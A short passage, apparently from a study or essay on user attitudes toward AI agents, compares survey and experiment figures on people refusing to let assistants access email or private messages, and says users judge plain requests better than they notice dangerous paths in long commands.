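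Some self-reports may be fairly accurate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 59% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, 22 of 34 (65%) refused to let the assistant read their private messages. The groups and requests differed, so the similarity may be coincidental. But people can probably predict how they will respond to a plainly worded request better than whether they will notice a dangerous path in a long command.
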